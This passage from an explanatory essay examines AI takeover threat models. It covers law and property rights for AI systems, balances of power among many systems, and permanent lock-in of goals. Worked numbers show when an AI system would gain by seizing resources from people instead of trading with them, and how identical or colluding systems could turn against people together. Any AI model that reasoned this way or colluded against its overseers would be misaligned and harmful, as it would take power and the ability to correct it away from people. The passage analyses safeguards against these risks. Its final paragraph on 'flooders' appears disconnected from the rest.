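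### Law, property and a balance of power

A more optimistic view is that even very powerful rivals can gain by obeying the law. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing good laws with future machines than about sharing values. AI systems would need contracts and property to deal with one another, so a system that robbed people might weaken rules that protected its own possessions.

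In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that the systems have something to lose. Suppose a system could either seize 100 units once or trade with people and gain 8 units every year. If it values a unit next year at about 5% less than one today, trading is worth 160 units, so it does better by trading. But if people have less to offer and the yearly gain falls to 3, trading is worth only 60 units, and the system does better by seizing the 100.

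People who could no longer offer much would then have to rely on AI systems to defend their property. Those systems might do so if they thought their own property was also at risk. They might also write rules that protect one another's interests and exclude people, as governments have often done to groups without power. The legal argument requires that people be able to block changes to the rules that protect them, though not that they run everything.

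Other writers prefer many systems to one because the systems can check each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could safely use a variety of very capable systems because differences between the systems and limits on their communication would make collusion difficult.

Having several powerful AI systems instead of one makes people safer only if the systems are different enough not to turn against people together and the defenders are strong enough to win. Suppose any powerful system has a 2% chance each year of turning against people. With one dominant system, the annual risk is 2%. Ten independent systems would produce an attempt once every five years on average, so the other nine would have to stop more than nine attempts in ten to make people safer than they would be under one dominant system. If all ten are copies of one model and turn at the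 same moment, the risk is 2% again and no system is left to resist.

Selection may weaken both conditions. Variety disappears if customers all choose the best model, and a system that grows slightly faster each year eventually outweighs the rest. People would have to keep enforcing competition law or limiting the size of the largest systems to maintain a balance. Supporters of a single ruler would instead have to get its goals right before it becomes too strong to correct.

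### When the rules can no longer change

Lock-in occurs when no one who has a reason to reverse a state of affairs is able to. In the past, rulers died and their successors often changed course. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this limit on how long a ruler's aims last. A digital system can keep exact copies of its goals, compare them to find errors and restore any that have changed. It could run institutions that pursued the same aims for millions of years. Exact copying would also end selection among the ruler's own agents, because they would no longer vary.

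A balance of many systems can turn into permanent rule by one, and because this lock-in is by definition irreversible, the chance that it has happened grows over time. If the chance is 1% a year, lock-in is more likely than not to have happened after 69 years, and about 87% likely after 200. If people can reduce the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance over 200 years falls to about 18%.

The power to change the rules can be dangerous, because a small group could use it to abolish the protections that Hanson, Salib and Goldstein rely on. A constitution that nobody can amend would prevent this, but it would also preserve any mistake in it. Many countries compromise by requiring large majorities for the most important changes. People can then still correct a harmful rule if enough of them agree while they can enforce their decisions.

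Changing course also gets harder as a trait spreads. If flooders are 1% of a million agents, banning them means shutting down 10,000. At 99%, it means shutting down 990,000, and the companies that own them will resist. With an advantage of 1.10 a round and one round a week, flooding goes from 1% to 99% in under two years.
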